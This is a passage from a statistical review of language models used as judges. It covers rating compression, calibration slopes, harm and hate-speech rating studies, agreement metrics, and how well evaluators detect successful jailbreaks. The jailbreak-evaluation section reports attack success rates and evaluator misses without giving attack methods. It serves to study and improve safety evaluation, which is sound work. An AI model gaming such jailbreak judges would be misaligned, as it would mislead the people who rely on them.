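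The calibration curve shows these patterns if there are enough items along the whole scale. When there are too few for a curve, researchers can fit separate slopes to the lower and upper halves. They should divide the items by model rating, because dividing by human label cuts off part of the scatter in the labels and makes the slopes too shallow.

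## Evidence on how language models use rating scales

Few papers report the calibration slope, which would reveal compression, but readers can often calculate it from a correlation and a response slope. In a large recent study of harm ratings, the calibration slope shows that all 23 models spread their ratings more widely than their accuracy justifies, which is the opposite of compression.

### Harm ratings in StereoTales

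Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers looked for other traits that the models added unusually often. They found 1,580 such associations, for example between high income and being Jewish, or being a woman and having an administrative job.

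A panel of 247 people in the UK then judged whether these associations reinforce harmful stereotypes, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated 50 associations, so each association received about eight human ratings. The same 23 models answered the same question three times for each association.

Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Le Jeune and colleagues also report each model's response slope. They don't report spread ratios or calibration slopes, but the spread ratio is the response slope divided by the correlation, and the calibration slope is the correlation divided by the spread ratio.

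| Rater | Correlation | Response slope | Spread ratio (derived) | Calibration slope (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.580 | 0.595 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.576 | 0.679 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.583 | 0.865 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.547 | 0.789 | 1.44 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.586 | 1.006 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.519 | 0.955 | 1.84 | 0.28 |

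A calibrated judge would have a spread ratio equal to its correlation, which is about 0.5 or 0.6 here. All 23 models have a ratio above 1, from 1.03 for GPT-4o to 1.84 for Mistral Small 4. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rates one association a point higher than another, the human labels for the two differ by only about a third of a point on average.

Someone who took Gemini's ratings at face value would greatly overestimate how much people's views differ from one association to the next, even though its response slope of 1.006 looks ideal. With that slope, a plot of its average rating at each human label would run almost parallel to the diagonal.

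### Few 5s and a wide spread

The same models gave the top score of 5 in 1.7% of their ratings, compared with 5.2% for people. Both groups gave a 1 about 14% of the time, so the models did not avoid the bottom of the scale.

A model can avoid 5s and still spread its ratings more widely than the human labels, because the labels are averages. Suppose eight people rate one association 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. They have used the whole scale, but the labels are 3.5 and 2.5, one point apart. A model that rates the associations 4 and 2 puts them two points apart without using either end of the scale.

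In StereoTales, the average human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.59, while different people's ratings of the same association had a standard deviation of 1.00. These figures imply that individual human ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 over the whole set, compared with about 0.61 for GPT-4o's ratings. Relative to individual people's ratings, GPT-4o would therefore have a spread ratio of 0.55 and would seem to use about half of the human range.

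GPT-4o's calibration slope would still be 0.56, because noise in the labels doesn't bias it. The model's ratings are less spread out than those of individual people, but still too spread out to predict people's ratings well.

The models' shortage of 5s may not require much reluctance to give the top score either. Their average rating was about 0.11 points below people's, and their individual ratings varied slightly less. A lower average makes 5s rarer and 1s more common, while a smaller spread makes both rarer, so together they reduce the share of 5s but leave the share of 1s roughly unchanged. If all the ratings followed bell curves with these averages and spreads, people would give a 5 about 5% of the time and the models about 3%, and both would give a 1 about 13% of the time. In fact, 1.7% of the models' ratings were 5s, so reluctance would have to explain only the gap between about 3%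 and 1.7%.

Errors also depended on the subject of the stereotype. On average, the models underrated harm by 0.13 to 0.31 points for stereotypes involving nine attributes, including age, religion, income, education and immigration status, and overrated it by 0.12 points for gender. Some developers' models were harsher overall than others', but after Le Jeune and colleagues subtracted each model's average, the pattern was much the same in every family of models. A calibration map that uses only the rating can't correct this, because a 3 for a stereotype about gender and a 3 for one about age have different expected labels.

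The panel was 89.9% White and lived in one country, so the direction of some of these errors may depend on who did the rating. A different panel could also change the spread ratios.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

The most detailed evidence for compression comes from the clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues, which concerns a clinical task rather than a safety one. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 drawings by older Americans.

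GPT-5's score was within one point of the true score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the trained image model's 91%. But the 92% includes 57 drawings that GPT-5 scored 1 even though their true score was 0 and nobody could recognize a clock in them.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) rated chatbots' replies to people in a mental health crisis from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). They chose the judge model by its mean absolute error and its within-one agreement, the share of its ratings that fell within one point of the experts' ratings. A judge that gave every harmful reply a 2 would have perfect within-one agreement on those replies without identifying any of them as harmful.

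Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors reflect an intrinsic tendency to avoid extreme scores. The boundary effect is a serious rival explanation, because any error on a drawing at either end of the scale has to be toward the center. GPT-5 gave the wrong score to 141 of the 197 drawings at the two ends, and these make up roughly 70% of its about 203 errors toward the center.

The trained model made fewer such errors with the same boundaries, but this could be because it is more accurate overall. The two models' response slopes also differ only slightly. Over the whole scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5's average scores covered about a quarter of a point less than the trained model's.

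The researchers tested two changes to the prompt to find out whether it was responsible. One added 30 example drawings with their correct scores, five for each level. The other removed the clinical wording, in case words such as "neuropsychology" led the model to give cautious scores.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | MAE | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording, no examples | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
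| Clinical wording, 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| No clinical wording, no examples | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Errors at both ends of the scale remained under every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reluctance to use extreme scores is intrinsic. However, any imperfect rater will keep making errors at the ends, so these errors could also come from ordinary inaccuracy. The examples more than doubled the share of correct 5s, which is more informative because it shows that much of the original shortage of 5s depended on the prompt.

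Removing the clinical wording mostly affected the top of the scale. Correct 5s almost disappeared, while correct 0s became slightly more common. This is consistent with a stricter standard for good drawings, but not with a pull toward the middle, which would have made both rarer. The new prompt also no longer referred to the published scoring criteria, so the test changed more than the tone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors look even more like strictness. It gave a 5 to only three of the 100 drawings that deserved one. When Zhang and colleagues split the scale between 3 and 4, Gemini put 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or higher in the lower group, and only about 1% of those that deserved a 3 or lower in the upper group. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 55% and 3%. Subtracting a constant bias would reduce errors like these, but would not reduce compression around the middle of this balanced set.

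Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on drawings from a group of Thai patients. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the American data, but the boundary effect applies to both datasets.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Measures such as bias and the calibration slope treat ratings as numbers with equal steps between them, but the many-facet Rasch model requires only ordered categories. It explains each rating by several influences, called facets, which here are the item rated, the question answered and the rater's strictness.

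Suppose rater $j$ answers question $i$ about comment $n$ by choosing one of several categories, where higher categories mean more hateful. The model describes the choice between category $k$ and the one just below it:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that the rater chooses category $k$, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing $k$ over $k-1$. The terms on the right are:

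- $\theta_n$, how hateful the comment is. A higher value makes every rater more likely to choose the higher category.
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the question. "Does this comment call for genocide?" should have a higher difficulty than "Is this comment insulting?", because a comment has to be more hateful before people say yes.
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of the rater. The name is misleading for harm ratings, because a severe rater sets a higher bar and therefore flags less.
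- $\tau_k$, the threshold for category $k$, which is the extra difficulty of moving up to it from the category below.

For example, if a comment has $\theta$ = 2, a question has $\delta$ = 0.5 and the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" has $\tau$ = 1, the log-odds of "strongly agree" over "agree" are 0.5 for a rater with a severity of 0. Between those two answers, this rater would choose "strongly agree" 62% of the time. That rises to 82% for a rater with a severity of −1 and falls to 38% for one with a severity of 1.

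Severity is similar to bias, but it accounts for the limits of the scale. If the comment had $\theta$ = 6, the same change in severity from 0 to −1 would raise the share of "strongly agree" ratings only from 98.9% to 99.6%. Measured in scale points, the two raters would look almost identical on extreme comments and far apart on borderline ones, but a single difference in severity explains both results. The model can also compare raters who saw different comments, as long as enough raters and comments overlap.

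The thresholds show whether raters use the categories as intended. For example, if a question has three answers ("no", "partly" and "yes") and thresholds of −1 and 1, a rater chooses "partly" 58% of the time for a comment with $\theta - \delta - \alpha = 0$. If the thresholds are in the wrong order, 1 and then −1, this drops to 16%, and "partly" is not the most likely answer for any comment. Statisticians call such thresholds disordered and usually merge the categories, since raters are treating the question more like a yes/no question.

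The equation has no term for how widely a rater spreads ratings. All raters share the same thresholds, and severity moves a rater's answers up or down. A rater who chooses "partly" for nearly everything would need separate thresholds that are much further apart. With thresholds of −3 and 3, the share of "partly" in the example would be 91%. Without separate thresholds, the rater would fit the model poorly, but the severity estimate would not show the compression.

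### Nine models on hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this model to Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 50,070 social media comments labeled by 11,143 people. The labelers answered ten questions about each comment, covering topics from disrespect and insult to dehumanization, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

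Hatefulness scores for 5,990 comments, calculated from language models' answers alone, had a Spearman correlation of 0.916 with scores calculated from people's answers. The models' answers, combined over ten questions and nine raters, therefore ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people's answers did. Individual answers from one model could still be much less accurate.

For the next comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They kept the human scores for the comments and questions fixed and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models had a lower severity than the median person, meaning they were readier to flag. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.4's severity was −0.18, while Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers to the same question were therefore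 about three times GPT-5.4's.

In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to rate more severely ($r$ = 0.52), which brought their ratings closer to people's. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training, reasoning or better judgment could explain the trend. The correlation can't separate these explanations, because newer models tend to differ in all three ways.

A model's severity depends on how the questions are presented and whom a comment is about. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, most models flagged less. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking MiniMax M2.5 one question at a time had the opposite effect and lowered its severity from −0.40 to −1.03. All nine models were more ready to flag comments about Muslims than their overall severity would predict, and most were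 less ready to flag comments about gay people.

The models' severity also varied by question, which a single severity value hides. The models were especially likely to answer yes when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to agree that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people called it genocidal, compared with only one model.

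Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the gravest questions more literally than people do. The prompt defined the genocide question as a call for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people". A model that answers no for a comment describing violence against disabled people may be applying that definition strictly, while people may be using the question to express how appalling the comment is. In that case, the models' lower ratings would come from a different interpretation of the question rather than a tendency to avoid high scores.

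The thresholds for the models' answers were in order for questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. For insult and status, one step was out of order. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, there was no clear order. Disordered thresholds mean that raters tend to skip some of the categories between the extremes, so they aren't a sign of compression either. The nine models still agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so agreement between models can't show that they use every category as intended.

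The disorder may have more to do with the questions than with the models. The collection's creators found that people also used the five answers to the genocide question poorly, and reduced the answers to two. The human scale in the study likewise has only two answers for dehumanization and violence. There may be few comments for which "neither" is a fitting answer to whether they call for genocide.

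### What papers mean by compression

Papers also use "compression" for several patterns that have little to do with narrow ratings. For example, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports a fourfold "variance compression" when a model rates survey answers written by language models, compared with a method that rates text by how similar its meaning is to reference statements. This refers to the variance of the rating errors, which was 0.21 for the model and 0.87 for the other method. A smaller error variance is desirable, and a judge that matched every label exactly would have an error variance of zero even though its ratings were as spread out as the labels.

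Other studies find a narrow spread among model ratings of the same item. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked models and people what impression tweets with unusual spellings gave of their writers. For each tweet, the models' ratings had a lower standard deviation than people's. But the human ratings came from people with different backgrounds, while the model ratings came from asking the same model repeatedly. The result therefore shows that rerunning a model doesn't reproduce the variety of human opinion, but not whether the model's ratings differ too little from one tweet to another.

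Models can disagree with one another less than people do and still give average ratings that vary more between items. In StereoTales, the standard deviation of ratings for a typical association was 0.61 among the 23 models and 1.00 among people, while the standard deviation of average ratings across associations was 0.76 for the models and 0.59 for people.

Compression can also refer to a change between two conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses ratings of how acceptable sentences are. People's ratings are closer together when they read the sentences within a longer text than when they read them alone. Regression to the mean could explain part of this change, because sentences that get an unusually low rating by chance will usually get a higher one the next time. However, the paper cites an analysis that still found the effect using total least squares, a regression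 method that allows for noise in both sets of ratings. When the context was an image instead of text, the effect nearly disappeared for people but remained for the models. This is good evidence that context affects models and people differently, but the compression is relative to ratings given without context, not to human labels.

Models' ratings can cluster at one end of a scale. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 10, and 37.3% of the ratings were a 10. The paper calls this "ceiling compression". On tasks where the confidence ratings varied more, they tended to be better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, although the correlation was weak (rho = 0.32).

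Language models' moral ratings can cluster at the bottom of the scale. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short stories about wrongdoing with average human ratings. Most models gave violations of social norms an average of about 0, the lowest possible score. Only models from xAI and Meta rated them at least as severely as people did. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. A general tendency to rate toward the middle of the scale would not predict this pattern.

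### Averaging over judges

Averaging several judges' ratings narrows their spread. When one judge rates an item too high and another rates it too low, the errors partly cancel, and the average stays closer to the middle than either rating.

How much narrowing to expect depends on why judges differ. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same set of calls on several qualities. On average, real differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance in the scores. The share was 74% for sentiment and 13% for integrity.

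If all the remaining variance were scatter specific to one model and one call, averaging seven models would divide it by seven. For a typical quality, 34.4% + 65.6%/7 = 43.8% of the variance would remain, and the standard deviation would fall by about a third. For integrity, it would fall by half. If instead some models simply scored every call higher than others, averaging would not narrow the spread of scores, because the same models scored every call.

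Removing scatter usually improves ratings. The individual models in StereoTales have an average spread ratio of 1.52 and an average calibration slope of about 0.37. The mean rating of all 23 models has a spread ratio of 1.29, a correlation of 0.64 and a calibration slope of 0.50. Averaging narrowed the spread of the ratings and improved their calibration, but the spread was still too wide.

Averaging can cause real compression when judges are well calibrated but respond to different things. Suppose each post's harm label starts at 50, and tone and content each add 20 points if bad or subtract 20 if good. The label is then 90 if both are bad, 50 if only one is, and 10 if neither is. One judge uses only tone and the other only content, so each rates posts 70 or 30. Both are calibrated, since the posts that either judge rates 70 have labels that average 70. But the average of their two ratings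 is 70 for posts labeled 90 and 30 for posts labeled 10, so its calibration slope is 2.

A panel of judges from different developers could have this problem, but a panel whose members share blind spots is less likely to. Fitting a calibration map to the average rating corrects it, whereas calibrating each judge separately would leave the slope at 2.

### Caution from training

Many researchers attribute unusual ratings to the training that makes chatbots helpful and safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who judge responses during training tend to avoid extreme scores, and that models learn to do the same. Sachdeva and Boudol think safety training makes models label a comment as hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. *Beyond Confidence* also links the many ratings of 10 in its results to alignment training.

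These explanations are compatible, because training could make a model cautious about diagnoses, sensitive to slurs and overconfident about its own answers. But an explanation that fits both too many and too few extreme scores predicts little until someone specifies which questions it applies to. The most direct test would be to compare the same model before and after safety training, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sachdeva and Boudol did.

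In StereoTales, models overrated harm for gender, a traditional focus of fairness research, and underrated it for age and income. These results fit a narrower version of the idea, in which safety training taught models which subjects are sensitive. They could equally come from the text that models learned from before that training, or from the views of the UK panel.

### Vague levels

A judge may also give few extreme scores because the prompt doesn't make clear what they require. The clock-drawing prompt defined a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction", without specifying how crooked a hand or number could be. StereoTales asked raters to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", a choice that depends on how forcefully a rater expresses views as well as how harmful the stereotype is.

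More specific wording sometimes works. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses a scale from −2, for extreme harm or grave crimes, to +2, for exceptional and often self-sacrificing virtue. Its labels matched the median of three human annotators for 18 of 20 reference acts. With so few acts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, and reference acts are likely to be easier to rate than ordinary cases. The paper also doesn't compare this scale with a vaguer one.

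Some changes in wording had little effect. Jo and colleagues found that a detailed rubric barely reduced the differences between scales. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), reordering the levels in a rubric or relabeling the scores did not fundamentally change how often most judges gave each score, but changing the score attached to a reference answer did so substantially.

This fits the clock-drawing results, where examples with scores more than doubled the share of correct 5s. Examples seem to give a judge information that a verbal definition doesn't about where people set the boundaries between scores. But the examples need reliable human labels. If a developer labels a mildly rude reply as a 5 for harm, the judge may start giving 5s to other mild replies.

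## What compression does to cut-offs, averages and midpoint scores

Compressed ratings can still put items in the right order, so compression matters little if a platform only wants to know which posts to review first. It causes errors when someone compares a rating with a fixed number or assumes the difference between two averages is accurate.

### Precision and recall at a cut-off

In the running example with a cut-off of 70, the human labels flag items D and E, the shifted model flags only E, and the compressed model flags nothing. Precision is the share of the model's flagged items that people also flag, and recall is the share of human-flagged items that the model also flags.

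$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

True positives ($TP$) are items that both the model and people flag. False positives ($FP$) are items that only the model flags, false negatives ($FN$) are items that only people flag, and true negatives ($TN$) are items that neither flags. $F_1$ combines precision and recall into one number, and is low if either is low.

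The shifted model has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. The compressed model has a recall and an $F_1$ of 0, and its precision is undefined (0/0). It still agrees with people on three of the five items, because both rate those three below the cut-off.

Lowering the cut-off fixes the flagging for both models. A label of 70 corresponds to a rating of 60 from the shifted model and 55 from the compressed one, and at those cut-offs each model flags exactly D and E. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off. Since it depends only on the order of the ratings, both models have a perfect curve, and neither curve shows that a cut-off of 70 would fail. A paper that recommends a judge for a filter should therefore also give precision and recall at the cut-off the filter will use. Researchers should choose that cut-off on different items from those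 used for the reported results, because otherwise the results will look too good.

Precision also depends heavily on how common harm is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 5,000 of each, it flags 4,500 harmful responses and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is 95%. If only 100 of 10,000 responses on a platform are harmful, it flags 90 harmful responses and 495 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 15% while its recall stays at 90%.

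Precision-recall curves suit rare harms better than the more common ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of harmless items flagged. The ROC curve would be the same for the test set and the platform, even though 85% of the flags on the platform would be false alarms. Accuracy is even less useful here, since a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

### Five names for one coefficient

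A cut-off turns ratings and labels into yes/no decisions, for which the usual correlation coefficients are all equal. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, explain why Pearson's $r$, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient all reduce to

$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)}}$$

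Phi and the Matthews coefficient are both names for Pearson's $r$ between two yes/no variables. Spearman's rho has the same value here, because ranking gives every "no" one rank and every "yes" another, and this change of units doesn't affect Pearson's $r$.

For Kendall's tau-b, a concordant pair consists of a true positive and a true negative, so there are $TP \cdot TN$ of them. A discordant pair consists of a false positive and a false negative, so there are $FP \cdot FN$. The judge puts the two items in different classes in $(TP+FP)(TN+FN)$ pairs, and people do so in $(TP+FN)(TN+FP)$ pairs. Substituting these counts into the tau-b formula gives phi.

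A paper that reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall for yes/no verdicts has therefore given the same evidence three times. Cohen's kappa, the version without weights, does add something:

$$\kappa = \frac{2(TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN)}{(TP+FP)(TN+FP) + (TP+FN)(TN+FN)}$$

Phi and kappa have the same numerator, apart from the factor of 2. Phi divides it by the geometric mean of the two products in kappa's denominator, while kappa divides it by their ordinary mean, which is at least as large. The two measures are equal if both are zero or if the judge flags as many items as people do. Otherwise, kappa is closer to zero, so a gap between them means the judge is stricter or more lenient than people. For the shifted model at a cut-off of 70, phi is 0.61 and kappa is 0.55, because the model flags one item and people flag two.

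The gap doesn't show whether the people or the judge flag more posts. Suppose people flag 40 of 100 posts and a judge flags only ten of those. Phi is 0.41, kappa 0.29, $F_1$ 0.40 and accuracy 70%. If people flag ten posts and a second judge flags those ten plus 30 others, all four numbers stay the same. The first judge misses three quarters of the harmful posts, while the second is wrong about three quarters of the posts it flags. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting all four counts, or at least precision and recall.

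Kappa also corrects for agreement by chance, which can be very high for rare harms. If two judges each flag ten of 1,000 responses, with no flags in common, they agree on 98% of responses but their kappa is −0.01. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high raw agreement among real safety judges in one category of misuse, but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero.

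At a cut-off of 70, the compressed model flags nothing, so phi is undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting such a result as not available, along with the counts. If researchers instead leave such results out of an average over many kinds of harm, they may be removing the kinds for which the judge failed completely.

### Abstentions, ties and invalid outputs

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers about judges, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Eleven were mainly about graded scores, seven about comparisons between pairs, and only three about yes/no verdicts. The papers handled ties, refusals, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" verdicts in different ways and rarely presented their approach as a deliberate choice. The survey gives less support to the warning about redundant coefficients, because the papers that reported several correlations almost always calculated them on graded or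 combined scores, where the coefficients do differ.

An example in the paper shows how much abstentions matter. A judge and people each sort 100 items into "met", "not met" and "cannot assess", according to whether a response meets some criterion.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Accuracy | Kappa | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Counted as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
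| Kept as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | – |

If researchers leave abstentions out, they measure performance only on items where both sides gave a verdict, and a judge can improve its result by abstaining on difficult items. Rao and Callison-Burch want such results reported with coverage, the share of items that remain. Counting abstentions as "not met" hides them, and a safety filter with the criterion "this response is harmful" would then let through everything the judge couldn't assess. If researchers treat "cannot assess" as a third category, the result depends on how heavily they weight confusing it with each of the other verdicts, so they need to state those weights. The correlation coefficients are also no longer equal, because the verdicts now have more than two values.

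Papers should also report the number of ties between two responses and the number of outputs with no usable rating, and explain how each was counted. A rise in outputs with no usable rating is often the first sign that a prompt has become unstable or that the content has changed.

### Low error and missed jailbreaks

As the StrongREJECT results showed, an evaluator that rarely flags anything can have a low MAE if harm is rare. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found the same problem when they tested several evaluators on the 1,361 human-rated responses from that study, about 21% of which were successful jailbreaks. The results below, except for refusal matching, use Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, as the judge.

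| Evaluator | MAE | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 0.191 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.384 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconstruction game | 0.152 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Refusal matching | 0.556 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

For the yes/no question, the judge decides whether the response complies with the request. In Davis and colleagues' reconstruction game, a model reads only the response and infers the request. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction matches the original request in at least three of five comparisons with decoys.

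The yes/no question had the second-lowest MAE but by far the lowest $F_1$, because the judge identified only ten of the 291 jailbreaks. It answered yes so rarely that its MAE of 0.191 was within about 0.012 of what always answering no would have given. Refusal matching, which only looks for refusal phrases, as string matching did in the original study, had the highest MAE but a much better $F_1$.

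Of the human-labeled responses from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, 45% were jailbreaks. The yes/no question's recall was still close to zero, but its MAE rose to 0.439, while the MAE of refusal matching fell to 0.297. The MAE ranking of these two evaluators therefore reverses between the two datasets, and much of the reversal comes from the different shares of jailbreaks.

The rubric's low recall resembles the compressed model's failure at 70. In a separate test on responses sorted by type, Qwen's rubric scores averaged about 0.39 for refusals, which should get 0, and 0.46 for substantive answers to harmful requests, which should get 1. Davis and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.5 because they say the original rubric doesn't define one, and most substantive answers fell below it. A lower cut-off would find more of them, but with averages this close it would probably also flag many refusals.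 The problem is partly due to the small judges or the replication, since the rubric had an MAE of only 0.077 on the StrongREJECT responses in the original study.

The choice of judge also changed the results of simulated attacks. With the yes/no question, the success rate of an attack called I-GCG ranged from 6% to 88% across three judge models, with 50 attempts per model.

Mu compared six jailbreak evaluators and got much better results for StrongReject, with an $F_1$ of 90% on one dataset and 85% on the other. Mu used a larger judge, a cut-off that StrongReject's developers had released, and different responses, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

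The JailMeter-Eva dataset contains 330 responses, of which 73 are jailbreaks. JailbreakBench, which asks a judge for a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of them correctly. Always answering no would have been correct for about 78%. JailbreakBench's precision was 64.7% and its $F_1$ was 69.6%, which implies that it found 55 jailbreaks, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms. It would have put the success rate at 26% instead of 22%. This error is fairly small only because the 18 missed jailbreaks offset 18 of the 30 false alarms.

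JADES did best on both datasets. Its figures on JailMeter-Eva imply that it found 67 jailbreaks, missed six and raised ten false alarms. Mu used JADES's published cut-off of 0.25, well below the middle of its scale from 0 to 1. The other dataset comes from JADES's developers and might suit its definition of success, but that can't explain why JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva.

### Differences between two systems

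Suppose one chatbot's responses have an average harm label of 40 and another's have an average of 20. A judge that compresses its ratings toward 50 with $k$ = 0.25 gives them average ratings of 47.5 and 42.5. The neutral value cancels out of the difference, which leaves

$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = k(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B) = 0.25 \times 20 = 5.$$

A developer who required an improvement of at least 10 points before releasing a new model would reject one that was 20 points safer if compression shrank the measured improvement to less than 10. A judge that rated everything 10 points too low would not cause this problem, because the error cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

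A standardized difference, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation of single responses, can stay the same under compression. If the gap is 20 and each chatbot's labels have a standard deviation of 20, the true standardized difference is 1. Compression reduces both to 5, so the result is still 1. A t-test is unaffected for the same reason.

Dividing the difference between two systems' average ratings by the standard deviation cancels out compression only if the judge compresses both systems' ratings in the same linear way and adds no noise. If the compressed ratings have a standard deviation of 5 and the judge adds random errors that also have a standard deviation of 5, the total standard deviation becomes √(5² + 5²) = 7.1, and the standardized difference falls from 1 to 0.71. If the judge compresses only the ratings of severe harms, it lowers the more harmful system's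 average more, and dividing by the standard deviation can't correct this. Even when compression leaves the standardized difference unchanged, that difference doesn't show how many points safer one system is.

Judges can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples, each pair containing the original code and a language model's rewrite meant to make it easier to read. The two ordered the samples similarly (rho = 0.77), but the judge's gap between the original and rewritten code was 2.8 times the human's gap of 1.25 points. Most of the disagreement was about the original code, so a single value of $k$ wouldn't describe it. The judge may also have been closer to the truth, because the study had only one human rater and 20 pairs.

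Comparing averages from different judges is riskier still. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the most lenient judge scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national exam, 30 points higher than people did, and the strictest scored them 189 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Two equally good groups of essays could therefore seem to differ by 219 points if different judges marked them. The judges also scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this apparent compression is an illusion that arises whenever researchers group items by their human labels. When four other sets of essays were checked against a placebo, compression remained clear in two, was absent in one and was reversed in another. Correcting for $k$ would therefore require researchers to measure it on their own material.

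### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Researchers who need only an average can correct its bias without correcting each rating. They have people label a small random sample, calculate the judge's average error on it, and subtract that from the average rating of everything else. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the corrected average for $m$ labeled items as

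$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{x}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j - y_j).$$

For example, suppose the compressed model rates 10,000 responses that have no human labels, and its ratings average 41.25. People label another 100 responses drawn at random from the same traffic. These have an average rating of 41 and an average label of 14, so the model's ratings are 27 points too high on average. Subtracting 27 from 41.25 gives a corrected average of 14.25. The true average is 15, because a rating of 41.25 from this model corresponds to a label of 15. The labeled sample happened to be slightly less harmful than the rest.

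This is only a modest improvement on ignoring the judge and using the average label of 14. If the labels have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is about 1.5 points with the correction and 2 points with the 100 labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ makes better use of the ratings by giving them a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda(\bar{x}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar{x}_{\text{labeled}})$$

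With $\lambda$ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda$ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's ratings. The best value is the calibration slope, reduced slightly because the labeled sample isn't negligibly small. For the compressed model the slope is 4, which gives 14 + 4 × (41.25 − 41) = 15, the true average. The result won't be exact in practice, because real ratings contain noise and researchers have to estimate $\lambda$. Some descriptions of PPI++ restrict $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1. With that restriction, a compressed judge's ratings improve the estimate less than they could, unless researchers rescale them first.

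Although a correlation doesn't reveal bias, it does determine how much a judge is worth after the bias is gone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as the corrected average:

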